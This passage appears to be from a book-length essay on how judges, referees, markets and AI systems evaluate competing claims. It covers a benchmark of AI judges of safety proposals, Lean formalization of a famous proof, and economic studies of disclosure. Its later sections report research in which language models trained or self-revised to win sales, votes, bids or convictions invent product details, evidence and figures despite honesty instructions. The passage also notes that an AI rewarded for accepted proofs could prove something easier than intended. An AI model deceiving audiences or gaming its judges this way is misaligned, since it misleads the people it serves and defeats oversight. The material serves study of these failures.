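Funders and research managers often have to choose between proposals before there are any results to check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can make such choices in AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

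A question like this has no known correct answer, so the best available check was whether researchers in one pair agreed with those in the other pair, whom they hadn't spoken to. Before the discussions, they agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Afterward, they agreed 68% of the time on preferences they held with strong confidence.

Baig and colleagues' detailed results suggest that discussion doesn't explain the whole improvement. Agreement rose from 59% to 68% among strongly confident preferences but fell from 53% to 49% among all preferences. Discussion may have made confidence a better guide without making people agree more in general. The 68% also rests on just 65 comparisons. As at NeurIPS, talking within a group did little to bring that group closer to another one.

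The final test used 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher who was strongly confident had scored one at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, favoured it 60% of the time, and the worst did so about 41% of the time. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5's result was barely distinguishable from chance.

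Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they, like the human researchers, had been instructed not to. A developer who used such a judge to train a proposal-writing model would risk teaching it to echo the question.

A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The objection seems right, so the test measures quick impressions more than considered judgment. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which experts were right.

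Being good at other work didn't help models much in comparing proposals. Baig and colleagues found Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Sarah Wang's rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), found two newer models near chance and a third below it. Yet AI systems do well on research with a measurable goal. When Anthropic had AI agents try to reduce specific failures in other models, such as deception, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. Those agents could measure whether each attempt had worked, which a judge comparing two proposals can't do.

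### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the same refereeing problem as other sciences, since a referee may have to follow hundreds of pages of difficult argument. Unlike other scientists, mathematicians can solve it by writing their definitions, theorems and proofs in a programming language called Lean. Lean's core program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from earlier ones.

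The classification of finite simple groups is a severe test of both methods. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification lists them all. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), mathematicians announced the proof as complete in 1983, but it still had a gap, which took until 2004 and another 1,221 pages to fill.

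In October 2026, Axiom Math released a version of the proof that a computer can check from beginning to end. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. In the process, they found many mistakes in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typing errors or missing conditions, but Axiom called 34 of them noteworthy.

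The largest problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu explains that a proof published in 1986 relied on a claim that is false for a group called PSL₂(49). That group has only 58,800 elements, while the largest group on Axiom's list of exceptional cases has about 8 × 10<sup>53</sup>. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, to find another argument, which required proving a new theorem.

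Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. The flaw had survived for 40 years in one of the best-known proofs in mathematics, though its readers were highly competent and had good reason to care. They had probably believed the theorem because it fitted with everything else they knew, not because somebody had checked each line.

Lean's kernel can't make that kind of mistake, because it checks every step of a proof, however plausible the conclusion or famous the author. It therefore doesn't need an opponent to point out the bad step. The author does most of the extra work by writing the proof in a form the kernel accepts. That used to be too laborious for most mathematicians, but AI has changed this very quickly. About a week after the classification, Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which covers a reference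 work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry.

The kernel can't check whether the formal theorem means what people think it means. Suppose someone defined one of the families on the list so loosely that every group belonged to it. Lean would then accept a very short proof that every finite simple group is on the list, and the proof would be valid but worthless. A person who understands the subject therefore still has to read the definitions and the final statement. This is far less work than reading 43 million lines, but the definitions and final statement are also where an AI system rewarded for producing accepted proofs could cheat, by proving something easier than what its users wanted.

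Lean also can't determine whether a theorem was worth proving, which is much of what the NeurIPS committees disagreed about, and it is little help with a paper about patients or brain scans. A computer can check the statistics in such a paper, but not whether the numbers came from a real experiment.

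## Advertising by rival firms

In a market, the buyers are the judges and the reward is a sale. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which competition leaves buyers poorly informed, even though a rival seller has a much better reason than an unpaid referee to look for faults in a product.

Two companies each make a drug for the same condition. Each drug works for 20% of patients, and whether one drug works for someone is unrelated to whether the other does. At first, patients know only these odds. Half of them are eager and always buy whichever drug is more likely to work. The other half are cautious and buy it only if its chance of working is above 50%. Each company wants as many customers as possible and decides whether to let every patient find out if its drug works for them.

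- If neither company reveals anything, the eager patients split evenly and the cautious ones buy nothing. Each company sells to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of all patients.
- If only the first company reveals, the 20% of patients its drug works for all buy it, so it sells to 0.20. The other 80% know that it won't work for them. The eager ones among them turn to the second drug, which still has a 20% chance, so the second company sells to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.
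- If both reveal, the eager patients again split evenly, giving each company 0.25. At least one drug works for 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the cautious patients, who now buy it. That adds 0.5 × 0.36 / 2 = 0.09 for each company, making 0.34.

| Share of patients (first company, second company) | Second stays silent | Second reveals |
|---|---|---|
| First stays silent | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| First reveals | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

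Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does. Its sales are 0.25 rather than 0.20 if the rival stays silent, and 0.40 rather than 0.34 if the rival reveals. Both companies therefore stay silent, and only 10% of all patients end up with a drug that works for them. If the companies colluded to maximise their joint sales, both would reveal, because their joint sales would be 0.68, compared with 0.60 if only one revealed and 0.50 if neither did. Then 36% of patients would get a drug that works.

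Sceptical patients can't solve this problem, because the companies choose whether to reveal information before they know which patients their drugs will help. Their silence is therefore no evidence either way. In the compensation case, the claimant knew what the documents said, so withholding one suggested that it was unfavourable. Making the contest zero-sum wouldn't solve the problem either. If every patient were eager, total sales would be fixed, but a company that revealed information while its rival didn't would get only 20% of them, so both would still keep quiet.

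### When a company can test its rival's drug

The companies' goals stay the same, but each can now also reveal facts about the other's drug, including facts that hurt the other company. If both are silent, the first company can raise its share from 0.25 to 0.40 by revealing whom the second drug works for. The second company then does best to reveal whom the first drug works for, which raises its share from 0.20 to 0.34. Patients now know everything, and neither company can gain by going back to silence.

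Gentzkow and Kamenica give a general condition under which competition can't leave the judge with less information than collusion would, no matter what the parties want. Whatever the others have revealed, each party must be able to add just enough to reach any more informative result that the whole group could reach (the paper calls this *Blackwell-connected*). This is because, if colluding parties would reveal more than competing ones, at least one of them must prefer the more informative outcome, and it could have brought that outcome about alone.

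The condition can fail simply because research is expensive. Suppose one food company uses genetically modified ingredients and another doesn't. Evidence about whether these ingredients are safe would help the first company more than it would hurt the second, because uncertainty puts customers off. If each can do only a limited amount of research, the first does all it can and the second does none. If the companies colluded, both would do the maximum, so consumers would have twice as much evidence.

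Even when the condition holds, competition may leave buyers unaware of a fault that all the sellers share and none wants known, just as collusion would.

The model also assumes that producing information takes no money or effort, that everyone sees the results of any study, and that the parties choose at the same time. It further assumes that nobody can drown out a rival's evidence and that the judge takes in all the evidence without effort. These last two assumptions fit advertising badly, because shoppers see far more ads than they could check.

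### What drug companies do with their trials

Real drug companies sometimes behave like the silent ones in the example. Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, studied how companies reported their clinical trial results when regulators approved a promising competing drug. The approval made a company 13% less likely to report, and companies that did report were more likely to delay. Kao gives the example of Merck, which had trial results linking its painkiller Vioxx to heart attacks years before it withdrew the drug. Merck held them back because it feared an unfavourable comparison with Pfizer's competing drug, Celebrex.

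Competition led companies to report less about strong projects as well as weak ones. Besides bad publicity, companies worried about helping their rivals' research and losing patents. This makes silence harder to interpret, because a company with good results may also have a reason to withhold them.

The evidence on timing is mixed. *Navigating competition in pharmaceutical R&D disclosures*, a news item from the Rotterdam School of Management, describes research by Chandrika Rathee in which companies tended to report results sooner when competition intensified.

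Companies can also run trials of a rival's drug, which rescued the patients in the example. But they don't have to publish the results. In the 1990s and 2000s, Wyeth compared its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. According to *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024), Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of three with other funding. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when someone else tested it against the same drugs.

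Most of this difference came from selective publication. The difference shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Other norms were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain all of the change. But registration should help, because a register shows how many trials exist, which is the kind of information the sceptical judge needed about the claimant's five documents.

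Selective publication would matter less if rivals routinely tested each other's claims. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (2015) examined 319 trials published in 2011 that compared treatments directly. Companies funded 182 of them, but only 23 of those had two company sponsors, and only three were "truly antagonistic comparisons".

### Fees that no rival gains by exposing

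Sometimes a company has no reason to expose a rival, even when it could do so truthfully and at no cost. Gabaix and Laibson (2006) illustrate this with hotels in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*.

A room costs a hotel $100 to supply. The hotel charges $80 and makes up the other $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost it nothing to provide. Its guests don't think about extras when they book. A rival charges $100 with free extras, and considers running an advertisement warning people about the first hotel's fees for extras.

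The warning teaches guests to bring a mobile phone and leave the car at home. If they would pay $10 to avoid this inconvenience, a night at the first hotel now effectively costs them $90, still less than the rival's $100. The advertisement saves each guest $10 and costs the first hotel $20 per guest, but it brings the rival no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

If only some guests are unaware of the extras, the result depends on their share. Suppose that share is *a* and competition pushes the room price down until the hotel just breaks even. The room then costs 100 − 20*a*. An aware guest pays that price and bears inconvenience worth 10, for a total of 110 − 20*a*.

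| Guests who are unaware | Room price | Total for an aware guest | Total for an unaware guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $84 | $94 | $104 |
| 50% | $90 | $100 | $110 |
| 40% | $92 | $102 | $112 |

The honest hotel can attract aware guests only if fewer than half of all guests are unaware. Above that level, the unaware guests subsidise the aware ones, so the aware guests don't want to switch.

Guests who reasoned like the sceptical judge would assume that an unstated price was high, so hotels would do better to state it. The scheme therefore depends on people who don't think about the extra cost. There may be many of them. Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer. People do learn from experience. Bank customers, for example, pay fewer of these fees the longer they have had their accounts. But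 companies keep gaining new customers and inventing new fees.

In the compensation case, the respondent gained whatever the claimant lost, and so had every reason to produce the damaging documents. A hotel that knows about a rival's hidden charges is free to expose them, but the guests get the benefit and the hotel earns nothing from doing so.

### Ski resorts that exaggerated their snow

Ski resorts report new snowfall every day, and skiers use these reports to decide where to go. *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?* (Zinman and Zitzewitz, 2016) compared the reports with two government measures for the 2004–05 to 2007–08 seasons. The resorts reported an average of 1.40 inches a day, while the government measures averaged 1.22 and 1.08.

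Some of the gap may exist because resorts chose unusually snowy mountains, but that can't explain why they reported about 0.24 inches more snow on weekend days, when more people were choosing where to ski, than on weekdays. The government estimates showed no significant weekend difference, and after allowing for them, the difference in the resorts' reports was still about 0.18 inches. Most resorts seem to have been fairly honest, but perhaps 10% to 15% added half an inch or more at weekends.

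Resorts exaggerated more if they had slopes for experts, who care most about fresh snow. They also exaggerated more if they didn't offer a money-back guarantee. These guarantees typically give a refund to skiers who quit after no more than one run. A guarantee makes exaggeration more expensive, though honest resorts may also be more willing to offer one. The evidence on whether nearby competitors made resorts more or less honest was inconclusive.

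Skiers weren't entirely fooled. Zinman and Zitzewitz's 2012 working paper, an earlier version of the same study, used visits to resorts' websites as a rough measure of interest. On weekdays, a resort got more visits when it reported more snow. At weekends, visits didn't detectably rise when the resort reported more snow, but they still rose when government data showed more.

Resorts may have kept exaggerating because they had little to lose. Kartik's model of costly lying suggests another possible reason. If skiers expect every resort to inflate its weekend figures, a resort that reports accurately will look worse than it is.

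In January 2009, a popular iPhone app made it easy for skiers to post their own snow reports from the slopes. In March, one skier wrote that a resort claiming 15 inches of snow had almost none. The 2012 paper found that weekend exaggeration fell by about a quarter of an inch more at resorts with good phone reception than at those without it, which was enough to more or less eliminate the exaggeration.

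The published version is more cautious about this result, moving it to a postscript and calling it "merely suggestive". Resorts with good reception may have differed in other ways, and other technology, such as slope webcams, was also spreading. If the effect was real, easier checking reduced exaggeration when competition between resorts had not. Skiers on the mountain could already see the snow, and the app let them tell people who were still deciding where to go.

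### Attacks on named rivals

A comparative advertisement names a competitor and claims that the advertiser's product is better, so it is one of the closest things in a market to a rebuttal. Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues (2015) studied US television advertisements for painkillers from 2001 to 2005 in *Push-Me Pull-You*. One of the researchers watched more than four thousand of them and noted which brand attacked which.

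The six main brands spent about $480 million on comparative advertisements, roughly two thirds of it on ads attacking Tylenol, the market leader. Motrin never attacked Tylenol, and Bayer never attacked Aleve. The brands in each pair shared an owner.

Anderson and colleagues estimated how much harm the attacks did, using a model in which each brand spends whatever maximises its profit. An extra dollar that Advil spent attacking Tylenol reduced Tylenol's profit by about $2, while an extra dollar that Tylenol spent praising itself cost each competitor between 3 and 18 cents.

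Attacks also helped brands that hadn't paid for them. When Aleve spent another dollar on attacking Tylenol, Advil's profit rose by 33 cents. Because an attacker keeps only part of the benefit, it may attack less than it would if it had a single rival. A debater with only one opponent doesn't share the benefit of a refutation with anyone else.

In a simulated ban on comparative advertising, every brand's profit rose. The brands would therefore have agreed to stop attacking each other if they could, but competition kept them attacking. In the second version of the drug example, by contrast, both companies sold more once each had revealed the facts about the other's drug. The painkiller model instead measures how advertisements change people's opinions of a brand, whether or not the claims are true, so it can't be used to determine whether anyone chose a better painkiller as a result.

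In the United States, a company can also sue a rival under the Lanham Act over false advertising that is likely to hurt its business, though consumers can't. Painkiller makers have used the law repeatedly. In a case that reached an appeals court in 1978, the makers of Anacin and Tylenol fought over advertisements that presented Anacin as better at reducing inflammation. Surveys showed that many viewers took this to mean that Anacin was better at relieving pain in general. The courts found that claim false and stopped the advertisements. Courts thus consider the impression an advertisement leaves, whereas under the perjury law in *Bronston* a witness could mislead with a true answer.

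Rivals also notice things that shoppers miss. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a drink that was prominently labeled "pomegranate blueberry" but contained only 0.3% pomegranate juice. The Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead in 2014, but a jury sided with Coca-Cola two years later. A lawsuit that takes years is of little use against a false claim about this morning's snow. A suit would also hold little appeal for the honest hotel, because it would struggle to show that it had lost any customers to rivals' hidden charges.

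### Spending as a sign of quality

Some economists take a more favourable view of advertising, even when it contains no facts. Anderson and colleagues trace this idea to Phillip Nelson's work in 1974. Buyers can inspect some qualities before they pay, such as the style of a dress, so sellers gain little by lying about them. Buyers discover other qualities, such as the taste of canned tuna, only by using the product. Sellers can easily make claims about these, but buyers can learn something from knowing that a company thought the advertisement was worth paying for.

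Suppose a company makes $1 on each sale, and a campaign costs $3 for every new customer it attracts. People who try a good product buy it ten times in all, so the campaign earns $10 − $3 = $7 per customer. People who try a bad one buy it only once, so its maker loses $2. Only the maker of the good product will run the campaign, so a buyer who understands this can infer from an expensive advertisement that the product is good, even if the advertisement shows only a smiling celebrity.

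Without repeat purchases, both companies would lose $2 by advertising, so neither would do it. The signal also fails if the bad product is so cheap to make that a single sale earns $4, because its maker then gains $1 from the campaign. Buyers must also be able to recognise a good product once they have tried it.

Buyers can't easily tell whether a painkiller worked, because a headache often goes away by itself. In the data that Anderson and colleagues used, Tylenol cost $2.15 a serving, compared with $1.17 for generic products with the same active ingredient. Advil cost $1.60, compared with 66 cents. The main brands spent between 17% and 29% of their revenue on advertising. Brands may differ from generics in details such as coatings, but heavy advertising was a poor guide to which pill contained the better drug.

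Ski resorts come closer to meeting Nelson's conditions. Skiers see the snow for themselves, and many return year after year, yet some resorts have still exaggerated their snowfall. This is consistent with Nelson's argument, which is about whether the product is good enough to bring people back, because a resort can be worth a second visit and still add an inch to Saturday's snow report.

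## Language models competing for buyers, voters and followers

A language model trained to write winning messages may start exaggerating without anyone deciding that it should, even though its instructions forbid it. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports this from simulated contests for buyers, voters and social media followers.

### How the contests worked

Each contest started from a real text. A model turned an Amazon product description into a sales pitch, a political candidate's biography into a short campaign speech, or a news article into a social media post. El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 texts of each kind for training and another 1,024 for testing.

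OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor who hates his own catchphrase. Each character read two messages based on the same text, commented on them, and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like.

During training, both messages came from the same model. In one method, the model learned to imitate whichever message most characters had chosen, along with the private reasoning behind it. In a second method, it also learned to predict the characters' comments. The trained model then competed against the untrained version on the test texts.

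The sales model had to write its pitch "while staying true to the provided description", and the other two prompts called for honesty in similar wording.

One test product was a Garmin watch case whose description didn't mention silicone. The untrained model's pitch left out the material too. After training on winning messages, the model wrote that the case was made from "high-quality materials". When the training also included the comments, it advertised "soft and flexible silicone material".

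The product wasn't in the training set, so no character had ever rewarded the model for calling this case silicone. The model had presumably learned from other products that concrete details sell. The case may have been silicone, but neither the model nor the buyer had the information to confirm it.

### How much deception rose

El and Zou report that a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% rise in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement with a 188.6% rise in disinformation.

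The first figure in each pair is the trained model's lead over an even split, in percentage points, so "6.3% more sales" means that buyers chose its pitch 56.3% of the time. The second is the relative change in how often a usually rare problem appeared. El and Zou checked for the problem by giving GPT-4o the source text and the message and asking whether the message was deceptive or, for elections and social media, whether it contained figures missing from the source.

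| Contest | Model | Wins against its untrained self | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1%, 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.43%, 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3%, 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.41%, 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4%, 53.0% | 5.70% | 6.97%, 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2%, 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41%, 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4%, 57.5% | 1.66% | 3.97%, 4.79% |
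| Social media | Llama | 52.8%, 52.4% | 7.78% | 6.64%, 5.53% |

(Where a cell has two figures, the second is for the training that included comments.)

Llama invented fewer figures on social media after training, while also winning more often. Qwen's large increase there still left it below Llama's rate.

Only the social media pair of figures in the summary comes from a single model trained in a single way. The 6.3% figure comes from Llama trained without comments, whose deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% figure comes from Llama trained with comments. The election pair combines Llama's vote figure with Qwen's disinformation figure.

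The 14.0% increase is also unreliable because it comes entirely from one of El and Zou's three runs of the check. That run flagged 18 pitches from the untrained model and 28 from the trained one, while the other two runs each flagged 26 from each model. The evidence for Qwen's increase on social media is much stronger. The count rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, with little variation between runs.

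These falsehoods can't explain most of the gains. Even if every additional post with an invented figure had turned a certain loss for Qwen into a win, that would account for only about 3 of its 7.5 extra points. For Llama's sales pitches, the same calculation gives 0.3 of 5.9 points. Unless the check missed many falsehoods, the models won mostly through better or more appealing writing, which also contained more deception.

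The choice of audience also mattered. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models gained about as many wins as before, or more. On average, deceptive marketing still rose, by 18%, but invented figures in the election speeches didn't change. Populist language, such as promises to "fight for the people", rose with both audiences.

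### What the buyer could see

The buyer of the watch case saw two pitches but not the description, so the buyer couldn't check either side's claims. The contest was zero-sum because each character chose only one message, but a model couldn't gain by exposing a falsehood because neither side could comment on the other's pitch. If a rival had been given a turn to reply, it could have said that the description didn't mention silicone, but the buyer would still have needed to see the description to know which side to believe.

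It isn't clear that rivalry caused the deception. El and Zou didn't test a version with a single message and no rival, and during training the "rival" was another draft by the same model. Wei, Desai and colleagues removed the rival in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) and got a larger effect.

One experiment used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. A small model acted as prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a juror played by a larger model. Its reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror moved towards conviction. When jurors started at a 10% probability of conviction, training the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised the average final probability from 59% to 96%. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

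One case was that of Francis Smith, tried in 1804 for killing Thomas Millwood at a time when people in Hammersmith were afraid of a ghost. The evidence included a warning to Millwood about his white clothes. The prosecutor told the juror that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night, a claim that wasn't in the evidence.

The same model played the juror and the auditor that found these inventions. It could spot many of them when its task was to compare claims with the evidence, but it still moved towards conviction as a juror.

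Training the prosecutor to recognise fabrications made it almost perfect at spotting them, but it still misled jurors about as often as before. Penalising misleading and coercive tactics worked better, cutting them by more than half, but it also reduced the gain in persuasiveness from 75% to roughly 27%. The prosecutor's fabrications resemble the judge hacking seen in debate training.

### Limits of the simulated audience and the checks

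El and Zou tested whether their simulated buyers behaved like real ones by showing 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products. The people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that the writing had become more appealing. It provides little evidence about deception, since at a rate of 2.6% only one or two of the 49 pitches would have been deceptive.

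Unlike the characters, real buyers can also return a case that turns out not to be silicone, leave a bad review or remember the seller's name. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to punish invented claims, which could reduce the problem.

The checks are narrow. The disinformation check looks only for numbers and other quantities that aren't in the source. It caught a post that gave 80 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, when the article said at least 78. It would miss an invented quotation, and it could flag a sum that the model correctly calculated from figures in the article.

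El and Zou compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels on 20 messages for each check. The two agreed on 18 of the 20 for most checks, including deceptive marketing. Half of the 20 messages didn't have the problem being checked for, compared with about 98% of sales pitches in the real data. Ten clean pitches are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent, even if none of them is wrongly flagged, and that rate would be enough to account for all of the flagged pitches. Comparing the same model before and after training reduces this concern somewhat, provided that the model's new style doesn't itself cause more false alarms.

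### Bidders that revise their own strategy

The models in those experiments changed through training. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let much larger models rewrite their own instructions instead. The researchers built 50 scenarios in which two bidders compete for a client's business. In one, the client wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. A junior developer would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and a senior one needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants.

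GPT-4o played the client and saw only what the bidders wrote. A second copy, the auditor, also saw the bidders' true prices and abilities, and counted the false claims. After a session, the bidder learned whether it had won and what the client thought, worked out why, and revised its strategy once. The table shows the results when the instructions didn't mention deception.

| Bidder | Sessions won, before → after | Turns containing deception, before → after |
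|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% |

All six moved in the same direction, but they were already deceptive before any revision, when 84% to 94% of sessions contained at least one falsehood. The increase in wins is hard to interpret because in the original single-round sessions the first bidder won at most 12% of the time and the second at most 8%, even though the client was supposed to choose one of them.

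Ying and colleagues also steered the revision by telling some bidders to win through honesty and others to deceive, using three models and ten scenarios. Gemini won every session after the honest revision. Ying and colleagues conclude that honest bidders needed more intense rhetoric to make up for deceiving less.

Their own measure doesn't really support that. They define intensity as the number of deceptive claims per session, and for Gemini and Kimi it rose to more than five after the honest revision, compared with about 3.7 after an unguided one. These bidders deceived in fewer of their turns, about 40%, but told more falsehoods overall. They only partly followed the instruction to be honest, so the result doesn't show how much effort real honesty would take.

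When bidders applied a strategy learned in one scenario to nine others, Gemini and Qwen won every time with the deceptive strategy, but Qwen won only 67% of the time with the honest one. A bidder can promise to meet the budget and deadline in any scenario, while an honest pitch has to be built around what that bidder is actually good at. Three models and nine scenarios are a small sample, though.

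The simulation ended before any bidder had to deliver the website, so the client had no later chance to catch a lie, even though the honest bidders' instructions warned that being caught lying would ruin their reputation. Human experts who read the same exchanges agreed with the client's choice 96% of the time, which suggests the client wasn't unusually gullible.

Some versions let bidders rebut each other by asking questions over several rounds. Falsehoods still appeared in 80% to 92% of sessions when the instructions didn't mention deception. Each bidder knew only its own true price and schedule, so it could point out an inconsistency but couldn't prove that a rival was lying. Its position was much like that of "Mr. Right" in the courtroom experiment when he had received no clue.

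### When the judges are people

The judges described so far have been AI models, but people can be judges too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, prepared for hours and could win £1,000.

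In the first experiment, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. When the same AI coached the debaters, the gap narrowed but did not close. In the last experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

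Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

People were very bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

Each listener heard only one persuader, so this was closer to consultancy than to debate. A live opponent might have exposed some of the false claims, but a human opponent would struggle to answer 37 of them. Even after coaching, the debaters made only four or five checkable claims per conversation. AI debate avoids this problem by letting a single refuted point decide the contest, but voters and shoppers don't have to follow that rule.

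### Are more persuasive models less accurate?

Language models often make false claims when they argue about politics, although the falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. The best evidence comes from an earlier and much larger study by many of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). It had 76,977 people talk to 19 language models about politics, checked 466,769 of the models' claims, and found that 81% were accurate overall.

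Several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most persuasive instruction was to use lots of facts and evidence. When one version of GPT-4o was given this instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than an older version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

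In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0% inaccurate. With the most persuasive combinations, a listener would therefore hear six or seven false claims per conversation instead of about one, but also more than three times as many true ones.

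Other results suggest that the false claims are a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that a larger number of inaccurate claims made a model more persuasive. Larger models given the same basic training were more persuasive and more accurate.

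The 2026 experiments support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the total number of claims was a better predictor of persuasion than the number of accurate claims. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

If listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, a persuader loses little by being careless about the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against, and the difference in size was not significant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently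 Wrong?* (2026) also found no clear overall advantage for the truth. AI persuaders succeeded 81% of the time when they were right and 78% when they were wrong, though the truth had a larger advantage with people who were more confident at the start.

These results look worse than those of Khan and colleagues, who found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. But the judges in that study heard both sides and could rely on verified quotations.

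Costello and colleagues gave all the newer models permission to invent evidence for a conspiracy theory, but the share of false claims varied widely. It was 89% for Gemini 3 Pro, 82% for Grok 4 and 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, yet Claude raised belief in the theory the most. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and only 4% of its claims were false.

Telling ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two thirds less persuasive when it argued for conspiracy theories, but barely changed how persuasive it was when it argued against them. So a developer can give the truth an advantage that listeners don't. But the rule had a similar weakness to perjury law, because the model could still mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context.

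Correction also worked. One person's confidence that the government was using aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory, then fell to 10% after a second conversation rebutted the false claims one by one. On average, people who heard a case for a conspiracy theory and then a correction believed the theory less than they had at the start. However, they had just learned that the first AI had misled them, and it had no chance to reply.

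## AI sellers and AI buyers in markets with hidden quality

In the bidding simulations, the client never found out whether the winner could deliver. A buyer who receives a product can at least partly judge its quality, and can then leave a bad rating, demand compensation or go elsewhere. The question is whether these responses keep AI sellers honest when the buyers are also AI agents.

The economist George Akerlof described the underlying problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. Suppose half the cars on sale are good and worth $12,000 to a buyer, and half are bad and worth $4,000. Sellers know which is which, but buyers can't tell before they pay, so they offer at most the average, $8,000. An owner who values a good car at $10,000 won't sell at that price. Once the good cars are gone, buyers offer at most $4,000, and only bad cars sell. The buyers' scepticism protects them from overpaying,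 but it also drives out honest sellers of good cars.

### What a lie earns

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market in which ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o sold products to ten others over ten rounds. Each seller privately chose whether to make high- or low-quality products and how to advertise them. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's ratings, and learned the true quality only after paying. The platform fixed the prices.

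| | Price | Cost to make | Worth to the buyer | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
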